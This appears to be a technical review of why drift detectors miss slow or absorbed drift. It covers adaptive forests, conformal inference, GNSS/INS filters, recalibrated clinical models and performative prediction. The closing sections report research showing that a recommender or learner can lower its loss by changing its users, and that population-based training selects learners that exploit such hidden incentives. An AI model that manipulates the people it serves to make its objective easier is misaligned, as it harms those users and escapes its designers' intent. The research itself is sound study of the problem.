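Judging by the earlier calculations, ADWIN may have missed the drift for a different reason. The frozen model's error rate rose from roughly 0.24 to 0.51 over the transition, or about 0.00027 per step, which is fast for slow drift. With 5,000 stable results behind it, ordinary ADWIN2 should raise an alarm about 650 steps into the transition. But Dasari lists a window size of 500 among ADWIN's settings, which the original method doesn't have. If this setting limits the window to 500 results, the two halves of the window differ by only about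 0.07 during the climb, while the alarm threshold is about 0.23. ADWIN would then miss the drift on the average path, as would any detector with a short capped window. Even an abrupt jump of 0.27 would barely pass the threshold, and Dasari reports that ADWIN raised no alarm on some streams with abrupt drift.

The tuning also favoured abrupt drift, because Dasari chose ADWIN's settings on that condition, first limiting false alarms before the drift and then minimising the delay after it. On the network data, ADWIN was more accurate under gradual drift (0.766) than under abrupt drift (0.618), though the schedule did better under both (0.901 and 0.884, respectively). These figures come from only three versions of the stream. On the loan data, averaged over all types of drift, ADWIN came within about a point of the schedule. The evidence that ADWIN is worse at gradual drift in particular is therefore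 weak, but the schedule did better on average on all three datasets.

Dasari also ran every policy with a model that updated itself after each example. In the first phase of the experiment, ADWIN triggered no retraining in any of the 27 gradual-drift settings, which combined three budgets, three delays before a new model goes into service, and three random streams. The budget and delay make no difference to a detector that never fires, so the 27 settings amount to three independent tests. Across all the gradual-drift runs with a self-updating model, ADWIN triggered about one retraining per run. The missed alarms did not reduce accuracy. Averaged over all types of drift in the synthetic data, accuracy was 0.772 with ADWIN and 0.774 with no retraining.

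The results may generalize only so far, because *When to Retrain* is a single-author preprint that tests a linear classifier and provides labels immediately after each prediction. Late labels would hurt ADWIN more than the schedule, because a schedule does not use an error stream to decide when to retrain.

Accuracy after retraining is also an indirect measure of detection. A model retrained during a transition learns from a mixture of the old and new concepts and soon becomes outdated. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) gives a constructed example of gradual drift in which one detector confirms every small change immediately, while another waits until the transition is over and adapts the model once. If each adaptation carries a large enough penalty, the slower detector yields better overall performance. A detector that finds drift promptly can therefore still lead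 to worse predictions.

### What real streams can't confirm

Real streams rarely come with a record of when drift happened, so experimenters often compare a model's accuracy with and without a detector and treat a gain as a sign that the detector works. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a logical fallacy. A correct alarm may improve accuracy, but so can a false one, because retraining on recent data can help even when nothing has changed.

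In their own tests on a dataset of forest types, a rule that repeats the last label was right 91.4 percent of the time, more often than any learning method they tried. On electricity prices it reached 84.8 percent, ahead of both models that used ADWIN (82.3 and 83.9 percent). Neighbouring records in these streams tend to have the same label, so a detector that raises frequent alarms at random can look useful because it makes the model rely on recent records.

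Gower-Winter and colleagues tested four drift detectors on 11 real or partly real data streams. Two of them, DDM and ADWIN, monitor a model's errors, and the other two monitor its inputs. After each alarm, a naive Bayes model or a Hoeffding tree restarted from scratch. The study compared these setups with more advanced online learners and with ordinary random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests retrained at fixed intervals without a detector, one version on all past data and the other on only the latest batch.

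The best method by median rank was an adaptive random forest that uses drift detectors, with a rank of 2. The forest trained on all past data came third, and the one trained on the latest batch came fourth. The Hoeffding tree ranked 13 by itself and 12 with ADWIN. But the adaptive forest had an advantage because it learned from each example as it arrived, while the ordinary forests had to wait for the next batch. When Gower-Winter and colleagues made all the forests update in batches, one of the two ordinary forests was the most accurate on each of the 11 streams, although the lead was less than one point on three of them.

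From this they conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it uses drift detection. Their figures support that, but they don't show that detectors are useless. A single tree plus ADWIN and a whole forest differ in more than drift detection, so it is cleaner to compare the same tree with and without ADWIN. Adding ADWIN raised accuracy on six streams, lowered it on four and made no difference on one. The largest gain was 17 points and the largest loss 5 points. All methods ran with default settings. The winning forest differed from stream to stream, so a user would have to know in advance which one to pick.

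One of the 11 streams, a set of insect recordings, contains incremental drift. A forest that learned only from the first examples was right 19.3 percent of the time, not far above guessing among the stream's six classes. The forest that retrained on the latest batch reached 58.4 percent, and ADWIN increased the Hoeffding tree's accuracy from 48.1 to 52.8 percent. Responding to drift clearly matters on this stream, but these accuracies don't show how many alarms ADWIN raised, how late they were, or whether a fixed schedule with the same number of restarts would have done as well.

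An accuracy score can hide differences between detectors even when the true drift times are available. Khan and Sadaoui know where the drifts lie in their synthetic streams, but they report only AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. On one gradual stream, all 11 single detectors combined with a Hoeffding tree scored between 0.49 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Adaptive forests reached 0.97 on the same data. These scores don't show whether the detectors missed the drifts or the trees learned too little from the short window of 50 examples used in the experiments.

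For real data, Wang and colleagues report the prediction error after removing the points their method flagged as outliers or drift. This makes the measure even harder to interpret, because a detector can lower its error by flagging points that are hard to predict.

Injecting drift into real data, as Cerqueira and colleagues did, keeps the complicated features of real records and gives a true starting time. But the shuffling removes seasons, trends and runs of similar cases, which make errors come in bursts and slow drift harder to separate from noise. Each trial also contains only one transition, a straight-line mixture of two fixed concepts. Purely synthetic streams simplify further, though they would make it easy to vary the drift rate over many orders of magnitude.

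The choice of real data also introduces bias. Dasari screened five real datasets and kept the two on which a shift measurably damaged a model and several independent streams were possible. One of the rejected datasets, a set of 590,000 card payments, showed significant shifts in 190 of 428 features without a consistent loss of accuracy. In 51 of 54 trial settings on that data, ADWIN used its entire retraining budget on false alarms before the drift. The two remaining datasets test detectors on streams where drift is known to do harm. They leave out a common case in which a detector causes trouble, when the data change a great deal but the model's accuracy hardly suffers.

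## What happens to the evidence when the model keeps learning or is recalibrated?

The delays calculated so far assume a frozen model, but many organisations update their model after every example or recalibrate it every few months. These updates can absorb a slow drift. If they keep pace with it, the error stream looks much the same after a large total change as it did at launch.

### A model that follows the drift

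The simplest learning model predicts a single number, such as the average reading of a sensor. After each reading x_t, it moves its estimate m_t towards that reading by a fraction η, the learning rate:

m_{t+1} = m_t + η(x_t − m_t)

If the true average rises by r per step, the gap between it and the estimate settles at r/η, as it does with a reference that forgets old results. But here the model itself follows the drift, so even a detector with an anchored reference receives errors that hardly change.

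With r = 0.00001, η = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the true average and the model's estimate settles at 0.001 within a few hundred steps. After 100,000 steps the true average has moved by 1.0 and the estimate by 0.999. If the model were frozen, a detector that adds up evidence against the old average would need about 7,500 steps to reach the 6.9 units used earlier. With the updated model, the gap of 0.001 adds 0.0000005 units per step, or 0.05 units over 100,000 steps. At that rate the detector would need 13.8 million steps to raise an alarm, and the average would have moved by 138 by then.

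That calculation treats the errors as independent, as standard detectors do. As with the forgetting reference, a running total without a tolerance would still reveal the drift, because the errors add up to about 100 and chance typically shifts that sum by only about 7. Adding a tolerance would hide the drift again. The estimate has absorbed the drift, so anyone who stored its value at launch could detect it by comparing that value with the current one. The comparison is not this simple for a large model, because many of its weights can change even when the world doesn't.

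### A noise estimate that grows with the errors

Drift can also be absorbed when the model is frozen. Many detectors divide each error by the model's typical error before testing it, so that one threshold suits every model. Suppose drift has shifted the predictions by b, and the noise has variance s². The average squared error is then s² + b². If engineers re-estimate the noise variance from recent errors without noticing the offset, they get s² + b². The average squared error divided by this new variance is 1, whatever the size of b.

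The next table shows how often a single prediction triggers an alarm if the limit is three standard deviations.

| Offset b | Noise estimate from launch | Noise estimate from recent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 1 standard deviation | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| 3 standard deviations | 50% | practically 0% |

When the noise is re-estimated, alarms become rarer as the model gets worse. A drift that is slow compared with the re-estimation barely raises the errors relative to the estimated noise, even temporarily. For example, with r = 0.00001, s = 1 and a noise estimate from the latest 1,000 errors, the average squared error after 100,000 steps is 1.005 times the estimated variance.

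Some evidence remains for a detector that adds up errors with their signs. The average standardised error is b/√(s² + b²), which is 0.71 at an offset of one standard deviation and can never exceed 1. An average of 0.71 is more than enough for a cumulative detector, but if the engineers also subtract the recent average error when they refit, this evidence disappears too.

### The blind spot of an adaptive forest

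*The Blind Spot Paradox*, by Raphaël Minato and colleagues at Université Paris-Saclay, measures absorption in a classifier used in practice, an adaptive random forest. The forest has ten Hoeffding trees, each of which updates its leaves after every example. Each tree also has its own ADWIN detector, which starts training a replacement tree at a warning and swaps it in when it confirms a change. Minato and colleagues added a separate detector outside the forest that monitors the whole forest's errors, as an operator would to learn about drift.

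Their synthetic streams have two normally distributed inputs, and the label depends on whether their sum exceeds a boundary. The boundary jumps once, and the size of that jump determines how much the error rate would rise without adaptation. They varied this rise, the error jump, between 0.02 and 0.50. The outer detector, a CUSUM with a fixed reference, a tolerance of 0.01 and a threshold of 50, caught fewer than 1 percent of the drifts at every error jump tested.

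An error jump of 0.33 adds 0.32 per step to the running total after the tolerance is subtracted, so the jump would have to last about 156 steps for the total to reach the threshold of 50. The forest usually recovers sooner, so the detector misses the jump. The total then sinks back towards zero, and any later alarm is due to chance.

Minato and colleagues replayed each stream from the moment of the change with some of the forest's learning switched off, to find out which part of it removes the errors. Ordinary leaf updates in the existing trees accounted for 98.6 percent of the removed error, the first tree replacement for 0.71 percent, and all later replacements for 0.56 percent. These shares depend on the order in which they switched the mechanisms on.

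The small remainder still affected how many drifts the CUSUM caught. At an error jump of 0.33, it caught 0 of 100 drifts with the full forest, 18 when the forest could replace only one tree, and 49 when it could replace none. Ordinary learning had left many running totals close to the threshold, and replacing trees prevented the last few errors needed to reach it. Even without any replacement, leaf updates hid about half of the drifts.

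A larger drift can be harder to detect when the model keeps learning. The average peak of the CUSUM's running total rose from about 5 at an error jump of 0.028 to about 33 at jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, then fell to 19 at a jump of 0.50, because the forest adapts faster to a larger shock. With a threshold of 25, the CUSUM caught no drifts with jumps below 0.11, 92 percent of those near 0.33 and 4 percent of those at 0.50. A threshold of 8 reliably caught drifts with jumps above 0.15 but caused too many false alarms once the stream contained background errors.

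For error jumps below 0.120, no threshold both caught the drift reliably and kept false alarms within the limit Minato and colleagues had set. For jumps between 0.20 and 0.40, they could calibrate a threshold of about 22. When they extended the range to 0.50, the calibration failed in most of their statistical resamples.

Minato and colleagues simulated price series modelled on four exchange-traded funds. Three kinds of volatility, 12 transitions and 30 random repetitions gave 1,080 drifts. A Page–Hinkley test found none of them when it monitored the adaptive forest, but found 932 when it monitored a single Hoeffding tree, which Minato and colleagues treat as non-adaptive once it has converged. EDDM found none with the forest and 882 with the tree.

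One remedy tested was a static forest, made of Hoeffding trees without internal detectors. Its errors persist after a drift, and the Page–Hinkley test found 913 of the 1,080 drifts. On the synthetic streams, the test missed none when the error jumped by 0.25 or more. But the persistent errors lower the forest's accuracy, which was about 0.745 at the largest jump, compared with 0.985 for the adaptive forest.

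### Does the blind spot extend to slow drift?

Most of the drifts in *The Blind Spot Paradox* are abrupt. Those in the synthetic streams take a single step, and the simulated price series change over 100 to 1,000 steps. Minato and colleagues list gradual drift among the cases still to be explored, so extending their results to slow drift is an inference.

A forest that keeps learning could adapt to slow drift fast enough that a CUSUM on its error rate never registers it. Suppose the forest recovers from most of an error jump within about 100 steps. Under steady drift, its excess error would then settle at roughly 100 times the drift rate, so a CUSUM with a tolerance of 0.01 would accumulate nothing from drift slower than 0.0001 per step. At just under that rate, a frozen forest's error rate could rise from 0.20 to nearly 0.70 within 5,000 steps, and the CUSUM on the adaptive forest would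 miss all of it. Slow drift should be easier to absorb than a jump, because the forest never has to recover from a large rise in error.

However, a forest may not adapt at a constant pace. A leaf that averages over every example it has received reacts more and more slowly, like DDM's running error rate, so the gap could widen until the internal detectors replace the tree. The one result on a real gradual stream, a set of insect recordings with a single true transition, also looks different from the synthetic ones. On that stream, the Page–Hinkley test raised 7 alarms when it monitored a single Hoeffding tree and 86 when it monitored the adaptive forest.

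Minato and colleagues attribute these frequent alarms to unnecessary tree replacements. With ten internal detectors testing at every step, the forest replaced a tree by chance about once every 170 steps when nothing had changed. Each new tree has had little training and makes a burst of errors, which the outer detector flags as drift. On noisy data, an operator would therefore probably get many alarms and be unable to tell which one marked real drift.

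### How ADWIN can succeed on a forest and fail on a linear model

ADWIN did much better than the cumulative detectors in the same experiments. It found 1,063 of the 1,080 drifts in the simulated price series when it monitored the adaptive forest, and 959 when it monitored the static one. This seems to contradict Dasari's result, where ADWIN hardly ever raised an alarm on a linear model that learned from each example.

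Most of the gap comes from a difference between the two error streams. A CUSUM raises an alarm after a fixed quantity of excess errors, whereas ADWIN raises one when a stretch of errors stands out from the rest of its window. By construction, the price series contain no errors before the drift. After 4,000 correct predictions, about seven wrong ones in a row are enough to trigger ADWIN2 at δ = 0.002. A forest that recovers within 100 steps has usually made those errors long before it recovers.

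Dasari's linear model was wrong on 23.8 percent of examples before the drift. If the window setting of 500 acted as a cap, an abrupt rise to 50 percent would have to last roughly 120 steps to be detected, and by then a model that learns from every example has probably undone much of the rise. Gradual drift causes no sudden rise. Minato and colleagues saw the same weakness on real data. On the gradual insect stream, where error rates before the drift were between 16 and 26 percent, ADWIN's F1 score on the adaptive forest was 0.06.

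A default setting can also make ADWIN appear to miss drifts that it can detect. In River, a widely used Python library, an external ADWIN tests for change only at every 32nd step by default, while the detectors inside the forest test at every step. With these defaults, ADWIN missed more than half of the drifts with error jumps above 0.35. When both tested at every step, it missed fewer than 5 percent of those with jumps above 0.30. ADWIN's good results therefore apply to abrupt changes on clean streams, and are no reason to expect it to find a slow drift in the errors of a model that adapts to that drift.

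### Prediction ranges that widen instead of missing

Conformal prediction is a general way to produce prediction ranges that contain the true value with a chosen frequency, say 90 percent. It keeps a calibration set of past cases and records how far off the model was on each. It then makes each new range just wide enough to have covered 90 percent of those cases. The guarantee holds if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and drift breaks this condition.

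Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added a feedback rule. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and let α_t be the miss rate that the method currently requests from the calibration set. After each prediction, err_t is 1 if the truth fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The method then sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

With the step size used in the experiments, γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. A lower α_t makes the next range wider.

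The long-run miss rate stays near its target whatever the data do. If α_t falls below 0, the method returns an infinite range, which can't miss, so α_t must rise again. If α_t exceeds 1, the method returns an empty range, which always misses, so α_t must fall. It therefore never leaves the interval from −γ to 1 + γ. And because every step changes α_t by γ(α − err_t), the total change in α_t limits how far the misses can depart from their expected number. After T steps this gives

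|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

For T = 10,000 and a starting value of α_1 = 0.1, the limit is 0.018. The proof assumes nothing about the data or the quality of the model, so the result holds even for a model that predicts at random.

This guarantee is bad for a detector that monitors misses. α_t starts at 0.1 and can fall by at most 0.105, so the number of misses since launch can exceed the expected number by at most 21, however long the method runs and however much the data changes. A monitor that counts excess misses from launch and has an alarm threshold of 50 will never raise an alarm.

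Under the same drift as in the sensor example, a frozen model's predictions become off by one standard deviation over 100,000 steps. A fixed 90 percent range of ±1.64 standard deviations then misses 26 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. The adaptive rule lowers α_t from 0.1 to about 0.023, which widens the range by 39 percent, to about ±2.28 standard deviations. Its miss rate over the whole period averages about 10.02 percent, so the coverage record contains about 15 more misses in 100,000 predictions than the 10 percent target.

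If the model drifts so far that every finite range misses, the rule settles into a cycle of nine infinite ranges and one miss. Coverage is still 90 percent, but the predictions are useless. The drift shows up in the width of the ranges but not in their coverage.

Even α_t can stop showing the drift if the user also refreshes the calibration set. Gibbs and Candès did this in their test on stock-market volatility, refitting the forecasting model to the latest 1,250 trading days and calculating the calibration errors from the same period. They recommend refitting because it yields narrower ranges. But when the calibration errors follow the drift, α_t needs little adjustment and can stay near 0.1. The user can then see that the forecasts have become less certain only by comparing the widths of the ranges with those at launch. If the refitted model follows the drift well, even the widths hardly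 change.

Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over 500-day stretches for 12 stocks and indices. Coverage of the adaptive ranges stayed about as close to 90 percent as it would if each day had an independent 90 percent chance of being covered. With a fixed α, coverage sometimes strayed far from the target, for example when the ranges failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. The result was similar for county-level vote counts in the 2020 US presidential election, ordered by time zone to imitate the drift of election night.

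The guarantee applies to the long-run average, so coverage can still miss its target in any single period. A very small γ makes the method behave like a fixed range, while a large one makes the widths unstable. Gibbs and Candès show that the best γ grows with the square root of the size of the shift per step, which users seldom know. Their bounds for shorter periods also assume that the model is not refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes both restrictions with a method that adapts to the size of the shift.

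### Slowly growing errors in navigation filters

In aircraft navigation, the absorbed error can be a position error of several metres. An inertial navigation system calculates position from accelerometers and gyroscopes, and its errors grow over time. A satellite receiver's distance measurements are noisy but normally don't drift. A Kalman filter combines the two. It predicts the next position from the inertial data, compares the predicted distances to the satellites with the measured ones, and corrects the position by a fraction (the gain) of the difference (the innovation). Fault detectors usually test the innovations.

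A satellite's clock sometimes drifts, so the error in the measured distance grows a little every second. In the equations of *A Novel Fault-Tolerant Information Fusion Method for Integrated Navigation Systems*, a fault f in a measurement shifts the innovation by f and the position estimate by the gain times f. The next prediction starts from the shifted position, so the next innovation contains the new fault minus the part the filter has already absorbed.

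In a simplified filter with one measurement and a constant gain of 0.05 per second, a distance error that grows by 0.1 metres per second makes the innovation settle at 2 metres, for the same reason that the gap of the sensor model settles at r/η. The position error keeps growing by 0.1 metres per second. A real filter uses several satellites at once, and the healthy ones limit how far the position shifts, so the filter absorbs the drift more slowly and less completely.

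Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion for Tightly Coupled GNSS/INS System*, call the absorbed part a filter fault and point out that it makes detectors based on innovations less effective. Their remedy relies on having more satellites in view than the filter needs to fix a position. A projection removes from the innovations everything that a wrong position could explain, so what remains depends only on whether the satellite measurements are consistent with one another. A second detector tests the filter's prediction.

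In a simulated flight of 418 seconds, one satellite's error grew by 0.1 metres per second. The comparison method, AIME, averages the innovations over a sliding window, here 10 seconds long. The new method raised its alarm 12 seconds earlier than AIME, when the distance error was 1.2 metres smaller. For a sudden fault in an accelerometer, the lead was only 2 seconds, and when both kinds of fault occurred together, the two methods were about equally fast. This pattern fits the explanation, since a gradual fault gives the filter the most time to absorb it.

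*Multi-Source, Fault-Tolerant, and Robust Navigation Method for Tightly Coupled GNSS/5G/IMU System* reports a similar test, in which a satellite's error grew by 0.1 metres per second for 100 seconds. The largest position error was 7.54 metres, or 1.26 metres when the system detected and excluded the faulty satellite. The paper's new detector caught the fault 4 seconds sooner than AIME. When a 5G base station drifted as well, the alarms came after 36 to 42 seconds, by which time each faulty measurement was off by about 4 metres.

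Absorption can also make the wrong component look faulty. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Method for a Deeply Integrated BDS/INS System* describes a simulation with a faster error of 1 metre per second on one satellite. The error spread through the shared position estimate to the other satellite channels, and some healthy channels then showed larger errors than the faulty one.

Small faults are hard to detect in any case. *A Robust Extended Kalman Filter Algorithm* lists missed and false detections of small faults as a weakness of the usual chi-square test, which compares squared standardised innovations with a threshold. Safety engineers therefore also calculate how much harm an undetected fault could do. According to the review in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026), researchers have computed worst-case failure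 slopes for Kalman filters from the innovations, and have used a detector built from current and past residuals to bound the risk of undetected faults.

The same filter can also absorb drift in a helpful way. Wang and colleagues left slowly growing accelerometer errors out of their tests because these hardly affect the position. The filter estimates the inertial sensors' bias as part of its state and corrects for it at every step. Slow satellite errors and slow accelerometer errors both leave little trace in the innovations, but only the satellite errors pull the estimated position away from the true one. The two can't be told apart from the innovations alone.

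### Recalibrated risk models in medicine

Hospitals use clinical prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of an event such as death after surgery. Many are logistic regressions, which add up weighted patient characteristics and an intercept and convert the sum into a probability. As care improves or the mix of patients changes, the predicted risks stop matching actual outcomes. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* calls this calibration drift and cites the logistic EuroSCORE, a heart surgery model that soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved quickly.

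The basic check, which *Perioperative risk scores* calls calibration-in-the-large, compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. The mildest repair, according to *Learning from drops*, adjusts only the intercept until the two match. A further step also rescales the spread of the predicted risks. If the characteristics no longer predict the event as they did, the model needs new weights.

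Frequent recalibration helps accuracy. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy tested performed better than leaving the model alone. Recalibration on the most recent data did best at the shortest updating intervals. Strategies that re-estimated more of the model never did better than recalibration and often needed far more data.

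But adjusting the intercept resets the number that the basic check monitors. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* gives an example from lung surgery, though the cause there was a new population, not the passing of time. Recalibration moved one model's intercept from −2.465 to −3.119, which cuts every patient's predicted odds by 48 percent. The model's AUC was 0.694 before and 0.695 after, since the adjustment leaves the order of the patients unchanged. The average prediction was right again after recalibration, so only a comparison of the new intercept with the old one would reveal the change.

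*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. The complication occurred in 2.4 percent of patients in a cohort from Suzhou, China, and 9.7 percent in one from Fuzhou, and an intercept adjustment corrected the model for this difference. If the rate changed over time instead, the same kind of adjustment could cause the same loss of evidence.

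Suppose instead that this rise had happened steadily over ten years in one hospital with 1,000 such patients a year, and that the staff reset the intercept every year to match the previous year's results. Each year would bring about 7 more cases than the model predicted, but no single year would stand out, because chance alone typically moves the difference between two years by about 11. By the last year, there would be 97 cases where the original model predicted 24, a gap of about 15 standard deviations. The yearly resets would have raised the intercept by about 1.5 in total.

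Recalibration can also hide that a model has stopped working. A model that gives every patient a 5 percent risk passes a check of average predicted risk against the observed event rate if 5 percent of patients have the event. If patient characteristics gradually become less predictive, yearly adjustments of the intercept keep the average right while the ranking of patients gets worse, and only a measure such as AUC would show the decline. Using a model can also change how patient characteristics relate to outcomes, as *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* notes about a tool for patients with suspected heart attacks.

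### The case for absorption

If accurate predictions are all that matters, continued learning solves the problem of drift. In the runs without any retraining, Dasari's linear model reached an accuracy of 0.960 on network traffic after the drift if it learned from every example, and 0.287 if it stayed frozen. On loan applications the figures were 0.715 and 0.489. In both cases the updated model needed no alarm, because the drift had done little damage to its accuracy.

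The sensor example leads to the same conclusion. Over the 100,000 steps, the frozen estimate adds 0.33 to the average squared error, on top of a noise variance of 1. The updated estimate adds about 0.005, nearly all from jitter caused by noise in the readings, while its lag behind the drift adds only 0.000001. Lowering the learning rate to about 0.0007 would balance these two sources better and cut the added error to about 0.0006. Freezing the model would restore the evidence, but it would add several hundred times as much error as updating at that rate. The static forest also lost accuracy, though less.

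The argument assumes that answers keep arriving, that they arrive soon after the predictions, and that they are correct. The third assumption fails in the satellite example, where the filter updated on measurements that were drifting away from the truth. Each correction made the position estimate worse while keeping the innovations small. Late answers cause a milder problem. If they arrive 10,000 steps after the prediction, even a perfect learner trails a drift of r = 0.00001 per step by 0.1, which is a hundred times the gap in the sensor example.

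An alarm can also be useful when the model stays accurate. A bank may want to know that fraudsters have changed their methods even if its classifier has adapted, and an engineer may want to replace a worn sensor whose bias the filter has been correcting for months. The reason for an alarm is stronger when an agent plans for the worst case over a set of possible models. If the agent re-centres that set on recent data, the set may still contain the truth, but a safety review for the original set no longer applies. Operators can't detect this from the errors, because the updates have kept them small. They would need a record of how far the updates have moved the model, or a frozen copy whose errors they can still measure.

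## Why is drift that an agent causes itself hard to flag?

Comparing a model with a frozen copy works when the world has changed by itself. It can fail when the model's own predictions or actions caused the change, because the frozen copy may fit the altered world just as well. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges that customer a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. The paper also lists recommendations and forecasts of traffic, crime and stock prices as cases where a prediction influences what it predicts.

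### Data that depend on the model

Learning theory usually assumes that the data come from one distribution, D, whichever model someone deploys. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a function D(θ), the distribution that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss of that model on a case Z, the average loss after deployment is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

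They call this the performative risk. An organisation that retrains regularly fits each new model to data that arose under the previous one:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helps to produce returns the same model, because its predictions are already the best possible ones for that data.

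Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of coin. For the first kind, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.25θ. For the second kind, the prediction is 0.5 − θ and the true probability is 0.3 − 0.25θ. Before anyone uses a model, the first kind lands heads 70 percent of the time, so the first model has θ = 0.2. The next table shows how the first kind changes through repeated retraining. The last column gives the number of predictions a detector needs to collect the 6.9 units of evidence used in earlier examples.

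| Model | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance while the model is in use | Average squared error | Predictions needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.190 | 1,100 |
| Second | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.181 | 16,000 |
| Third | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.179 | 260,000 |
| Stable point | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 | no gap |

An organisation that retrains after every 500 predictions would usually get no alarm in any round, because the model's average squared error falls each time. The error would have been 0.21 if the predictions had no influence on the coins. Comparing the average prediction with the average outcome wouldn't reveal the drift either, because both are always 0.50 across the two kinds of coin. Yet the model has moved the first coin's chance of heads from 0.70 to 0.767.

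Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data change little enough when the model changes. Specifically, D(θ) may shift by at most ε per unit of change in θ, and ε must be smaller than γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward and β how fast its slope can change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, the factor is 0.25.

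When the response is stronger, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and is wrong every time. Any error-based detector with a reference from before deployment would raise an alarm. A mild influence is harder to notice because retraining converges before much evidence builds up.

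The same thing happens to models that learn continuously. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learner whose average regret against the best fixed model in hindsight falls to zero also converges to performative stability. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant of retraining that deliberately slows the pace and prevents large jumps between versions. Smaller jumps probably also give a monitor less evidence at each step.

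A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods that search for stable points converge to a maximum of the performative risk. Directly minimising that risk has a different problem, which is that a model can lower its loss by making the outcome more predictable. In the coin example, the risk is lowest, at 0.170, when θ = 0.4, which raises the chance of heads to 0.80.

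### A recommender that seems to improve

Suppose a recommender always shows a user the same kind of item and predicts a click. At first the user clicks with probability 0.6. Each showing closes a fraction 0.0001 of the remaining gap between that probability and 1, so the error rate after n showings is

0.4 × 0.9999^n

It falls from 0.40 to about 0.15 after 10,000 showings and to 0.02 after 30,000. The recommender never changes, so a frozen copy would show the same improvement.

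The running total of a CUSUM that looks for errors above 0.40 keeps falling back to zero. DDM keeps lowering its stored minimum. ADWIN does respond, since it tests for a difference in either direction, but its alarm would come after roughly 4,000 showings and would signal a drop in the error rate. An operator can't tell from the error stream whether the recommender has learned the user's taste or changed it.

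The improvement can also hide harmful drift that has an outside cause. Suppose an outside change raises the error rate by 0.00003 with every showing. The recommender's influence at first lowers it by 0.00004 per showing, so the error rate falls slightly overall. It returns to 0.40 only after about 6,000 showings. By then the outside change alone would have raised it to 0.58, but a detector with a reference of 0.40 is only starting to accumulate evidence.

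In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) simulated drift caused by a classifier's own predictions. Their program drew cases from clusters along a single feature, and the classifier predicted one class for positive values and the other for negative values. Each time the classifier labelled a case correctly, the program made that case's cluster more common, so the stream gradually filled with cases the classifier got right. DDM missed the drift in every setting, across several strengths of influence. ADWIN, which they treat as a monitor of the inputs, detected it reliably except at the weakest strength.

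### No untouched record

When drift comes from outside, engineers can often measure the error rate during a quiet period and use it as a fixed reference. Self-induced drift begins when the system goes into service, so every record of the system in use already contains some of its influence. Engineers can compare these with records from before the launch, but the launch may coincide with a new season, a marketing campaign or a different mix of users, any of which could also explain a difference.

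Sometimes a model has already influenced even the earlier record. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version and notes that general practitioners already see the third version's scores and may act on them, so patients' records may reflect the older model's influence.

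An agent's data also come only from situations that it chose. For example, a delivery robot might fail on 10 percent of its trips through the lobby and 40 percent of its trips through the loading dock. If it uses the lobby for nine trips in ten, it fails on 13 percent of trips overall. If a new policy splits its trips evenly between the two routes, the overall failure rate rises to 25 percent, and a detector raises an alarm although neither route has changed.

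The opposite error is worse. Suppose the dock deteriorates until 70 percent of trips through it fail, and the robot learns to use it for only 4 percent of its trips. The overall failure rate is then 12.4 percent, slightly lower than before. If the robot stops using the dock altogether, it collects no more evidence about the dock, so nobody would notice a later repair.

### Learners that gain from changing their users

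In the recommender example, the influence is a side effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a training method can make a system exploit such side effects. They point out that a recommender can increase its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict, and that the accuracy metric does not distinguish between the two.

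In two small tests, a learner can gain from influence that its designer doesn't want. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number stops varying in the next round. The high prediction therefore raises the loss slightly now but lowers it later. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The designer has told the agent to value only the current reward, so it should always defect.

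Ordinary learning algorithms behaved as intended almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners then often gave up immediate reward for more reward later, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. The loss and rewards had not changed, but selection favoured learners that happened to improve their own conditions.

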